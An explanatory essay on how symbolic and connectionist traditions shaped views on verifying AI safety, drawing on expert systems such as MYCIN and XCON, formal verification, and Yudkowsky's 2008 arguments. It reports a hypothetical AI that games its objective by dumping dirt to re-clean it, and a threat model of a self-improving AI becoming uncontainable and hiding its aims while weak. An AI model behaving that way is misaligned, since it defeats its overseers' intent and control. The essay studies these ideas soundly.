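# How symbolic and connectionist allegiances shaped AI safety researchers' views of verifiability

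## Two traditions of AI and four ways to check a system

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has two long-standing traditions. Symbolic AI builds systems from explicit symbols, logical inference and rules that people usually write. Connectionist AI builds networks of simple units and sets the strengths of the connections between them by training on examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are very large connectionist networks.

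Researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish that such a model will behave acceptably. The disagreement may follow the old division between symbolic and connectionist AI, with people trained in logic asking for proofs and people trained in neural networks accepting tests. Determining whether it does, and whether their training is the reason, requires some definitions.

### One decision, written down and learned

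In the symbolic tradition, a programmer who wants a car to slow down when it is going fast on a wet road writes the rule "if wet and fast, then slow down." Each term names a condition or an action, so a person who has never seen the car can read the rule and object to it.

A connectionist version needs only one unit. It receives a 1 or a 0 for "wet" and a 1 or a 0 for "fast", multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and signals "slow down" if the total is above zero. Training might settle on weights of 2.1 and 1.9 and a constant of −3.0. Wet and fast together give 1.0, so the car slows down. Wet alone gives −0.9, fast alone −1.1, and neither gives −3.0, so in those cases the car does not slow down. The unit's decisions match the written rule in all four cases, but the rule is not written anywhere in the unit, which contains only three numbers. Another training run would have produced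 different numbers. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared connection strengths to the program in a conventional computer, except that many networks program themselves.

A real car has to get "wet" out of a camera image, which takes layers of units. In *Intersymbolic AI*, Platzer (2024) writes each layer as *f*(*Ax* + *b*), which multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *A*, adds offsets *b*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function *f*. Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the outputs fit the examples. The arithmetic is easy, but Platzer finds it nearly impossible to give the individual weights a clear meaning, especially in language models with up to a trillion of them. This is where he separates symbolic AI, whose building blocks each carry meaning, from neural networks, whose building blocks have their effect only as a whole.

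Platzer works in logic, but he describes limits of symbolic systems. He writes that they are interpretable in principle but not necessarily at full scale. Someone also has to write down everything the system needs to know, which he considers nearly infeasible for common sense.

A third tradition, probabilistic AI, is easy to misclassify. Its practitioners name the quantities that matter and state how each affects the probabilities of the others. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the road is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of rainless days. A Bayesian network represents such quantities in a diagram, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each. Given a wet road, it yields a probability of rain of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Given a dry road, the probability is just under 3%. In Platzer's logical version of the example, rain always wets the road,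 so a dry road rules out rain entirely. Probabilistic programs extend the idea to ordinary code that includes random choices, which a computer can use to infer the likely causes of an observation.

Probabilistic models have named variables, as in symbolic AI, but their numbers often come from data and their answers include uncertainty. Platzer splits this tradition, placing Bayesian networks on the symbolic side and Bayesian statistics on the other. Several safety researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, belong to the probabilistic tradition, although their requests for proofs can make them look like part of symbolic AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) describe the field's recent past in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and credit probabilistic representations and statistical learning with bringing AI together with statistics, control theory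 and neuroscience.

Other researchers draw on both traditions through neurosymbolic AI, which combines trained networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, defines it as a cycle of translating symbols into a network and a trained network back into symbols. The second translation is harder, and for large language models he calls it "a daunting task, if not impossible".

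### The argument of 1988 and the commitment to scale

The best-known argument between the traditions was about human thought. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* narrowed it to whether mental representations have parts. Both sides held that mental states represent the world, and both accepted that a network of neurons could run a symbolic system. The symbolic side did not have to claim that the mind stores its rules explicitly.

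They illustrate this with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. This operation covers every conjunction, however long. In their simplified network, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The label "A&B" contains an "A", but the node itself has no such part, and an engineer could swap all the labels without changing what the machine does.

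Fodor and Pylyshyn used this to argue for what they called systematicity. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily know only one of the two sentences. We would expect native speakers to have this ability if thoughts consist of reusable parts, but it would be a mystery if each thought were a separate unit. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, whatever the neurons are doing underneath.

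Smolensky took the other side, arguing that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. The system can therefore be described completely, formally and precisely only at the level of the units, not in terms of concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that spreading a representation over many units does not give it meaningful parts. Smolensky replied that they had underestimated what distributed patterns can do.

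The argument is still open. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raised a difficulty for the symbolic side, which *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells. A programmer can give a machine the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves" and still make it produce "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John", so reusable parts allow systematicity without guaranteeing it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the evidence for networks more positive in large language models than in earlier ones, and adds that people also depart from the symbolic ideal. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) denies that networks have reached human-like compositionality. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically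 to combine parts, and found that it struggled with rules even slightly unlike those in its training data. Because this result concerns one specially trained model, it settles little about large language models.

Nobody in the 1988 debate was writing about safety, but Smolensky made a concession that bears on it. He wrote that when people put knowledge into written rules, others "can reliably check whether conclusions have been validly reached". He thought this was why science and law rely on such rules, but he denied that skilled intuition takes that form. So a connectionist could grant that rules are easier to check and still hold that intelligence will not come from them. Some symbolic researchers were also open to connectionist ideas. In a draft comment on Smolensky's article, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987), John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, called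 the idea of a level beneath symbols plausible enough to be worth exploring.

Three decades later, the argument had moved from minds to engineering. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of training by reward, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, he says, researchers first built in their own understanding of the problem, which helped in the short run, but search or learning on a larger scale eventually worked better. He advises researchers to stop building in "how we think we think".

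This is a commitment to scale, which is not quite the same as connectionism. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 won by massive search. Platzer counts that as a success for symbolic AI because every move and rule has a clear meaning, whereas Sutton counts it as a defeat for people who wanted to put human understanding into the program. A researcher can be committed to scale without being committed to neural networks, although since about 2012 the two have mostly gone together.

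Sutton's essay bears on checking only indirectly, since it does not discuss safety. If he is right, a team that insists on a design people can read will usually get worse performance. He also thought loyalty played a part, and wrote of "psychological commitments to investment in one approach or the other". Luís Lamb, a neurosymbolic researcher, complained in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI* that disputes in the field dwell too much on "defending one's approach". These are participants' remarks, not measurements, but they make it reasonable to look for the influence of allegiance.

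### Four ways to check

Verifiability is how far anyone can establish that a system will behave acceptably. The term is vague unless people say which of four methods of checking they mean.

Proof, or formal verification, shows mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property for every input the statement covers. For the single unit above, the four sums are already a proof. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 100 pixels, more than a million million million million million, which is too many to check one at a time. A proof has to cover whole sets of pictures at once, which makes the mathematics hard.

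Inspection means looking at a system's workings. In legible design, the builders make this possible from the start, as with the written rule about wet roads. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network, after it has been trained, into parts and steps that people can understand.

Behavioural testing judges a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside. Platzer describes how it can mislead. If every training picture with rain was taken at night and every picture without rain during the day, a network meant to detect rain may learn to detect night instead. Testing it on pictures held back from the same set will not expose the error, because those pictures share the flaw. Testers therefore also search for failures, for example with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model past its safeguards.

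Construction restricts how builders make the system so that certain failures cannot arise. Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told Communications of the ACM that a bank transfer should still respect the old constraint that money leaving one account arrives in another, "even if it has neural nets in it". A more ambitious version moves part of what a network has learned into ordinary code and proves the code correct. Not everything will move, just as a physicist could typically program a rocket-steering method she had discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

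The physicist comes from Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries helped revise. It includes all four methods. It says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, but acknowledges that the methods available in 2025 could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

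In practice the methods overlap, since builders often restrict a design so they can prove something about it. People also tend not to say which method they mean. A researcher who says nobody can verify a language model and a colleague who thinks the same model can be made safe may agree on every fact, because the first may mean that nobody has a proof and the second may have tests and monitoring in mind.

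### The right system, and the system built right

All four methods need a specification to check against, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification was the right one. The distinction is older than modern AI safety. Lecture slides from UC Irvine take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm and summarize them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

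Russell and colleagues applied it to AI. They write that a proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even when the proof is flawless, the agent can fail to do what people want for two reasons. First, the assumption φ may be false in the real world. If we assume that rain always wets the road, it follows logically that a dry road means no rain, but that conclusion can be false inside a tunnel. Second, the requirement ψ may be wrong. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can score well by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean.

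A proof can't fix this, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to prove anything against. Russell and colleagues say that one cannot verify the specification. The problem applies to both rules and networks, so someone who raises it only against the other side's systems is probably being partisan.

### When an allegiance counts

An allegiance is a commitment to one approach, visible in a researcher's training, publications or projects. It can help explain a view about safety only if it came before that view. If someone takes up logic because they have begun to worry about networks, the worry explains the allegiance. Even when the allegiance came first, something else may explain the view. Smolensky reports that several leading connectionists of the 1980s had tried long and seriously to make the symbolic approach work, and that connectionists tended to reject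 it because the resulting systems were brittle and expert knowledge could not be expressed as rules. Their low opinion of rules may come more from that experience than from loyalty to networks.

When a researcher's earlier allegiance and later view do go together, there are three possible explanations. Years of work in one tradition may have shaped what the researcher accepts as evidence of safety. People who already wanted proof may have chosen symbolic work because it offered some. Or researchers may have responded to the same facts, such as rules being easier to prove things about, and would have reached the same view whichever tradition they started in.

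People who switch traditions help to separate influence from selection. Their views on safety should change after the switch if the new tradition influenced them, but should predate it if they chose the tradition because it suited those views. A third possibility is that the facts drive opinion. In that case, both camps' views should move together after mathematical results and experiments that both accept.

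## What engineers found when they checked expert systems and neural networks, 1975–2013

If rules are easier to check than neural networks, the engineers who checked these systems should have noticed, whichever kind they preferred. Their reports are good evidence because they predate large language models and most of the current argument over AI safety. The engineers also had practical reasons to look for faults, since they wanted doctors to take a program's advice or a factory to ship the right parts.

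Most of the record on the symbolic side concerns expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, often hundreds or thousands of them. A separate program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to each case.

### A blind test of MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system that a team at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. It often had to recommend drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. Anyone could read its rules, and a doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information and see the relevant rule.

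To find out whether MYCIN's advice was good, the team ran a blind test rather than asking experts to read the rules. Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported the results in 1979 in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case.

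Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which they received in random order and a standard format. Nobody told them that one prescriber was a computer program. They classed each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The first two count as acceptable below.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
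|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and on majority verdicts it tied with the hospital's own doctors. The doctors achieved their result partly by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once, whereas MYCIN was more selective. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. They had also tested the program on several hundred other cases, but without blinding.

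The ratings show how hard it was to define a correct answer. In one case, MYCIN chose penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight evaluators had made the same choice. The other four, who would have added a second drug, marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. There was no agreed specification to check the program against, so the evaluation relied on a panel of experts who disagreed with each other.

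The evaluation tested only behaviour, so MYCIN's readable rules were no help. Evaluators could have tested a neural network in the same way without having to interpret its weights.

### Checking the rules themselves

Rules can also be checked without running them. A later Stanford system, ONCOCIN, advised doctors at a cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. Its builders knew that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules has no errors. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that can search the rules directly, even before the rest of the system is ready to run.

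The checker first sorts the rules into groups that decide the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one chemotherapy combination. For each group, it lists every combination of values for the conditions its rules use, then works out which rules apply to each. If two rules apply to the same combination of values, they conflict when their answers differ, and one is redundant when their answers match. If no rule applies, one may be missing.

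The worked example concerns the dose of the drug cytoxan. Seven rules set the dose using three yes-or-no conditions, which give eight combinations: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. The checker found one redundant pair of rules, one conflict and two gaps. The conflict affected patients with low blood counts who were past their first cycle of chemotherapy but in their first since radiation. One rule lowered the dose because of the blood counts and the other did not. The gaps were two other combinations with low blood counts, for which the system had no dose rule.

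For a narrow claim, such as "no two rules in this group conflict", this check amounts to a proof, because the table's eight rows cover every possible patient. The proof depends on ONCOCIN's conditions being known with certainty, so that each patient falls into exactly one row. Suwa and colleagues point out that this would not always hold in systems like MYCIN, which draw uncertain conclusions. The table also doubles with every additional yes-or-no condition, so twenty conditions would need more than a million rows.

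The checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and most of the conflicts and redundancies it found came from someone giving a rule the wrong context. Staff also found its tables much easier to interpret than individual rules. Other engineers extended the idea. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program for Lockheed's expert systems that also looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

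But none of these programs could check whether a dose was right. ONCOCIN's checker would have found nothing wrong if every dose in the system had been ten times too high. When it proposed a missing rule, it left the dose blank for a person to fill in. A person also had to decide whether the gap mattered, since some combinations make no medical sense.

A neural network doing the same job, given the same three yes-or-no inputs, would produce exactly one dose for each of the eight combinations, so it could have no conflicts or gaps. For the two kinds of patient the specialist forgot, it would return whatever dose training happened to produce, whereas a program could find those missing cases in the rules.

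### What MYCIN's rules left out

The next attempt to use MYCIN's rules showed that people could read them but not understand them. William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, helped turn the rules into GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. The rules did not make a good textbook, as they should have if they held the specialists' knowledge in readable form. Clancey explained why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* in 1983.

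His main example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN doesn't include this reason for the rule. A doctor can follow the rule without knowing the reason, but can't judge whether to make an exception for a child with a life-threatening infection, because that depends on knowing that the harm is stained teeth and not, say, liver failure.

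Other omissions were harder to spot. MYCIN tried competing rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before considering alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. No rule stated that assumption, or that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Even the numbers in the rules were ambiguous. One rule assigns a "certainty factor" of 0.4 to *E. coli* as the cause of bacterial meningitis in a patient taking corticosteroids. Clancey found that such factors generally mixed two judgements, how likely a cause is and how important it is to consider that cause when choosing treatment, which a reader can't separate from the number alone. People make a similar complaint, on a larger scale, about the weights in a neural network.

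When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, the physicians often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. Clancey attributed this to how experts reason, not to carelessness. Experts go straight from the evidence to the conclusion because the steps in between are nearly always the same. Five years later, Smolensky made a similar point from the connectionist side when he denied that skilled intuition consists of written rules.

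Clancey also could not fix the problem by rewriting every rule as a chain of causes, because doctors cannot directly confirm many of the steps in an infection, and a student who works through all of them for an ordinary case is slow. He instead wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a general account of how bacteria enter the body, spread and multiply. Someone had to supply these explanations separately from the rules. A reader could check whether a conclusion followed from MYCIN's rules, but needed a medical education to check whether the rules were any good.

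### XCON and the cost of change

MYCIN was a research system, but XCON, originally called R1, was an industrial one. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check customers' orders for VAX computers and decide where the components should go in the cabinets. John McDermott and his associates built it at Carnegie Mellon University, and it had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980.

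DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain XCON (also called R1) themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account by Polit, a DEC employee, put the number at 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported 6,200 rules by 1987, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 60 a week.

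XCON still did its job satisfactorily, but changing it had become so difficult that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the whole system in it. Wright (1993) later described the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid as the most serious drawback of the approach. Polit reports that DEC trained its maintenance staff with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

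An individual rule was presumably no harder to read in 1987 than in 1980, but it was hard to know what else would happen if someone changed it. Programmers had hoped that rules would be modular, so that they could alter one without touching the others. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that the MYCIN team had given up on that hope by the late 1970s and had come to see a set of rules as something to design and maintain as a whole.

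Frequent changes also make assurance difficult. A check applies only to the version checked, so with half the rules changing every year, an inspection in January is a poor guide to the system in December. The same is true of a neural network that its owner keeps retraining. Some of the apparent difference between rules and networks comes from comparing small, stable systems with large, changing ones.

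### How badly can it fail?

Concern about unreadable programs predates all of these findings. In 1977 Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice and asked for programs that are "intelligible and explicit", without workings hidden in procedures whose purposes are obscure. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage. Most AI was symbolic in 1977, so Boden evidently did not think symbols alone made a program clear. MYCIN's dependence on the order of its rules is the kind of problem she had in mind.

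The harshest critic was David Parnas, a software engineer. In 1985 he argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, and that AI would not help. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) quotes his view that rules obtained by studying people are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Parnas wrote that programmers add another rule whenever they meet a case the old ones do not cover, and end up with a program whose behaviour they can hardly predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional software.

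Parnas did not expect much from proof. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and missile defence had no specification to prove a program against. He favoured careful engineering by people who had built similar systems before, but nobody had built a system similar to missile defence.

John Rushby, who worked on software assurance at SRI International, a research institute in California, wrote his report for NASA. He considered expert systems harder to trust than ordinary software. They usually had no specification, so a wrong answer might look reasonable until an autopsy was performed or a mechanic took the engine apart. When several rules applied at once, the inference engine had to choose between them, and a trivial difference in the input could change the choice and produce a very different output. The logic itself was also sometimes unsound. Interpreters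 for Prolog, a popular logic-based programming language, left out a check that valid reasoning requires because it slowed them down.

He also repeated Green and Keyes's observation about why so little checking took place. Customers did not demand it because no one knew how to do it, and without that demand no one learned how.

For critical applications, Rushby advised abandoning expert systems whose rules have no causal model behind them. He compared rules to assembly language, the low-level code that suits machines better than people, because rules make knowledge efficient to use but hard to examine. He wanted engineers to first write an explicit model of the subject that people could scrutinise, then derive the rules from it. Clancey had raised the missing reasons behind rules as a problem for teaching, and Rushby made supplying those reasons a condition of safety. The following year, Rushby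 and Whitehurst (1989) formally defined consistency and gave two ways of specifying what an expert system should do.

An explicit model also allows better tests. If engineers have an accurate mathematical model of an electrical circuit, they can put faults into the model, calculate the symptoms, and see whether the expert system finds the faults. They can repeat this automatically as often as they like, without needing a panel of experts to agree on the answers.

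Rushby suggested specifying the worst acceptable performance when nobody can specify good performance. One of SRI's expert systems planned how to load military equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could define the best loading plan precisely, but if the cargo was going to be dropped by parachute, the plane had to stay balanced as each item moved and then left it. An engineer can state that requirement exactly, and a separate program can test any plan by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage. Rushby put the question as "how badly can it fail?" in a short paper from the same year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988).

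Checking the finished plan may be the most useful idea in the record, and it has little to do with symbols. The program calculates the centre of gravity from the plan alone, so it would work just as well if a neural network had produced the plan.

Rushby also described a study in which an expert system predicted the severity of hailstorms from radar images only slightly better than linear models, which add up weighted measurements much as the car's single unit does. On 453 cases, the expert system scored 0.38 on a correlation measure, and the best linear model, fitted to only 75 cases, scored 0.36. Rushby noted that linear models cost a tiny fraction as much, but that they provide no explanations for their predictions and cannot recognise exceptional cases.

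### What proof had achieved

People often believe that rules are checkable because they associate symbolic AI with formal verification, since both use logic. In 1993, John Fox, who worked on medical expert systems, argued for combining the two, in passages that MIRI quotes. He wrote that other branches of engineering had moved beyond purely empirical testing because they had strong theories of design, which let engineers predict how a system would fail before they built it. He hoped that formal specification languages and verification could do the same for AI. They remove ambiguity and let a designer work out a system's properties before building it.

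Fox also acknowledged that formal methods were difficult and slow, and perhaps practical only for fairly modest applications. Their guarantees were only as good as the designer's ability to foresee the conditions in which people would use the system. He argued that real systems are open and that events nobody predicted will happen in them. Data can become corrupted, users make mistakes, and connected databases go wrong. Russell and his colleagues later captured part of this in their assumption φ about the environment.

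Engineers successfully used formal verification in this period on computer chips, flight and railway control, pacemakers and compilers. Nearly all of this was conventional software and hardware with clear specifications, and even there engineers used verification selectively. Bowen and Hinchey, whom MIRI also quotes, wrote in 1995 that one of the best-known industrial projects had applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system. These successes can't be credited to expert systems, which mostly lacked the specifications that a proof needs.

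### Neural networks as black boxes

The most famous early proofs about neural networks were about what the networks could not do. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) analysed networks with a single layer of trained weights. The standard example of these networks' limits can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose we want a single unit to signal when a road is wet or a car is fast, but not when both are true. The unit adds a weight *a* if the road is wet, a weight *b* if the car is fast, and a constant *c* in every case, and it signals when the total is above zero. It must not signal when neither condition is true, so *c* is zero or less. It must signal when only one is true, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* are both above zero, and so is their sum, *a* + *b* + 2*c*. Because *c* is not positive, *a* + *b* + *c* is at least as large as that sum, so the unit also signals when both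 conditions are true. Training cannot prevent this, but adding a second layer of units can.

Many symbolic researchers took the book as a reason to give up on neural networks. In the 1980s, connectionists who could train networks with several layers replied that the proofs did not apply to their systems. Both sides could reach their conclusions without disputing the mathematics, which suggests that allegiance can affect the conclusions people draw from a theorem even when they accept it. The dispute was about what networks could do, not whether they were safe. But the argument above is a proof about every possible setting of the weights, so weights do not in themselves make proof impossible.

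By the 1990s the usual complaint about neural networks was that nobody could understand one by looking inside it. In a 1996 passage that MIRI quotes, Blay Whitby called the safety problems of rule-based AI "as nothing" compared with those of newer methods such as neural networks. He thought that networks often seemed inscrutable "almost by definition". In his view, people could test a network on a number of cases and know that it worked, but they typically would not find out exactly how.

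Safety engineers agreed that neural networks were hard to check. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that a network's intelligence lies in its numerical weights and connections, and that inspecting them does little to explain a particular result. Kurd wrote in 2005 that a typical network's behaviour is scattered across its weights, which impedes its use where safety is critical. Nusser wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields were suspicious of even networks that were very accurate on the available data, because it was not feasible to prove that these networks would perform well on every possible input.

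These statements are weaker evidence than the reports on expert systems because they describe a difficulty in general terms, with nothing comparable to MYCIN's ratings, ONCOCIN's gaps or XCON's rule counts. They also all come from one review, which quotes them to illustrate what it calls a common view, so their agreement is unsurprising. Whitby's phrase "almost by definition" goes too far for small networks, since anyone can work out everything that the single unit for the car will do. It would take mathematics and experiment to find out how quickly this becomes impossible as networks grow.

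### Turning networks back into rules

One proposed solution was to extract rules from a trained network and check those. In 2005, Taylor suggested extracting rules about concepts that people understand, then analyzing their safety formally. Extraction is easy for the unit that slows the car, because trying all four combinations of inputs recovers the written rule.

Writing a unit as rules soon gets harder as the number of inputs grows. A unit with ten yes-or-no inputs that signals when at least five are true needs 252 rules of the form "if A and B and C and D and E", one for each possible set of five. A unit with twenty inputs that signals when at least ten are true needs 184,756. We could write "at least five of the ten" instead, but that works only when every input counts equally, which is rare in a trained network.

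A shorter list of rules might match the network in nearly every case. A proof about the list would apply to the network only where the two agree, and the cases where they differ could be the dangerous ones. Like MYCIN's rules, the extracted rules would also leave out the reasons behind them. Extracting "no tetracycline under the age of eight" from a network would not reveal that the drug can stain developing teeth. MIRI judged in 2013 that the methods were still fairly primitive and not yet widely applicable.

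### Who complained about what

Most of the critics in this record found fault with methods they were themselves developing or recommending, so they do not divide neatly into symbolic and connectionist camps. Clancey, Suwa and their colleagues built rule-based systems and published the faults they found in them. Fox worked on expert systems and described the limits of the formal methods he was recommending. Rodvold and Kurd called networks opaque while working on ways to use them in critical applications. Parnas, who belonged to neither tradition, also distrusted rules.

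Loyalty is unlikely to explain why people admit faults in the approach they work on. The record therefore supports the limited claim that rules are easier to inspect than weights, and that a program can search a set of rules for gaps and contradictions. It does not support the broader belief that rule-based systems were verified and networks were not, since hardly anyone had verified an expert system either. None of these engineers put an expert system and a network of similar ability through the same safety checks, so Whitby's ranking of the two was a judgement.

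Technical reports contain arguments but seldom motives, so it is harder to tell why each person held their view. Clancey's retrospective is a partial exception. He joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay on why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. Yet he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and by his own account he took more than a decade to see that this description was wrong, because the rules were only the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

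By Clancey's account, he noticed the fault despite his commitment to the symbolic approach, but that commitment led him to see it as missing knowledge that the team could supply by adding more representations. By 1993 he had concluded that being a "glass box" depends on the people who use a representation and is not a property of the representation itself. But he was looking back over eighteen years, after changing his mind about what knowledge is, and he may have remembered his younger self as more committed to the symbolic approach than he was.

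## What early writers on advanced AI said about designs humans can read

Clancey and Rushby worried about programs that might give a doctor bad advice or unbalance a plane. In the 2000s, a few writers began to worry that much more capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Some of them argued that nobody could make such a system safe without understanding how it worked. The most influential was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called MIRI. He was as scathing about symbolic AI as he was about neural networks, though people often place him in the symbolic camp because he attacked neural networks and asked for proofs.

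### What Yudkowsky wanted to prove

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. In *Stuck In Throat*, Hanson (2008) summarised the view he opposed. On this view, an AI that could redesign itself might go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, after which nobody could contain it. Its behaviour while still weak would reveal little about its aims, so people would have no idea what it wanted, in Hanson's paraphrase, "unless you have carefully proven that it wants what you think it wants". Hanson doubted that an AI could improve so quickly, and asked whether its creators could learn what it wanted by slowing its growth near the human level.

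Yudkowsky explained on 11 December that the proof would cover the criterion the AI uses internally to choose its actions, not what those actions cause in the world. He expected the AI to rewrite itself many times, and he wanted techniques that could keep that criterion intact through a billion rewrites in a row.

He also wrote that testing could not guarantee that an AI had the intended values, and a simple calculation shows one reason. If each rewrite independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of remaining intact after a billion rewrites. The builders could learn almost nothing about an error rate that small from a million successful test rewrites.

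A proof of this kind avoids one of the two difficulties that Russell and his colleagues later described, because it guarantees nothing about the outside world. The other difficulty remains, since the goals themselves may be wrong. Yudkowsky thought that no English sentence such as "make people happy" could specify them, and he did not want programmers to write in their own values either. He hoped to derive the goals from what humanity would want on reflection, which is much harder to specify than anything in ONCOCIN.

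His standard of evidence was correspondingly high. In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, from November 2008, he told designers to ask whether they were "forced to believe" that their AI would be friendly. He thought relying on anything less was like painting a flag on the computer's case and hoping that the AI would be friendly.

### Against both camps

Yudkowsky (1998) had rejected both traditions ten years earlier, calling them "flat wrong" in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, a message to a mailing list. At the time he thought programmers would have to build thought by hand. His example was Copycat, a program that finds analogies by combining simpler operations, such as linking and grouping. The message does not mention safety.

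By 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky's favourite example of good design was the Bayesian network. On 17 November that year he published *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, an essay about whether he built neural networks or expert systems, a question people often asked him. MinibearRex (2012) reposted it for a reading series with a summary that described these as just two of many possible designs.

In the essay, Yudkowsky granted that logic is good for checking that a conclusion follows from its premises, but he thought this was only a small part of intelligence. He did not expect traditional symbolic AI to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He also accused connectionists of marketing their method as a revolt against order, in which they stood for testing and their opponents for "mere Proof".

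He even thought a neural network was "more analyzable" than a program that reasons about whether Socrates is mortal, because the network does more of its work on the chip, where a researcher can look at it. Most of the thinking behind the logical program has already happened in the head of whoever typed in "Socrates is human". Clancey had found much the same problem in MYCIN, whose rules left out the specialists' reasons.

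Two of his examples fit neither camp. Bayesian networks are probabilistic and can learn from data, but mathematicians can prove the networks' calculations correct from the axioms of probability. The other was a robot he had seen a presentation about, which learned to run in about a minute using a network of about twenty artificial neurons modelled on biology. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the network worked.

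In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, published on 7 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. They could run neural networks on a supercomputer, wait for the Internet to become intelligent, type in an enormous number of common-sense facts, copy the brain, or simulate evolution. The list included both connectionist and symbolic approaches. "If you don't know how your AI works, that is not good," he wrote. He thought copying the brain or simulating evolution would work eventually, but that the builders would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome.

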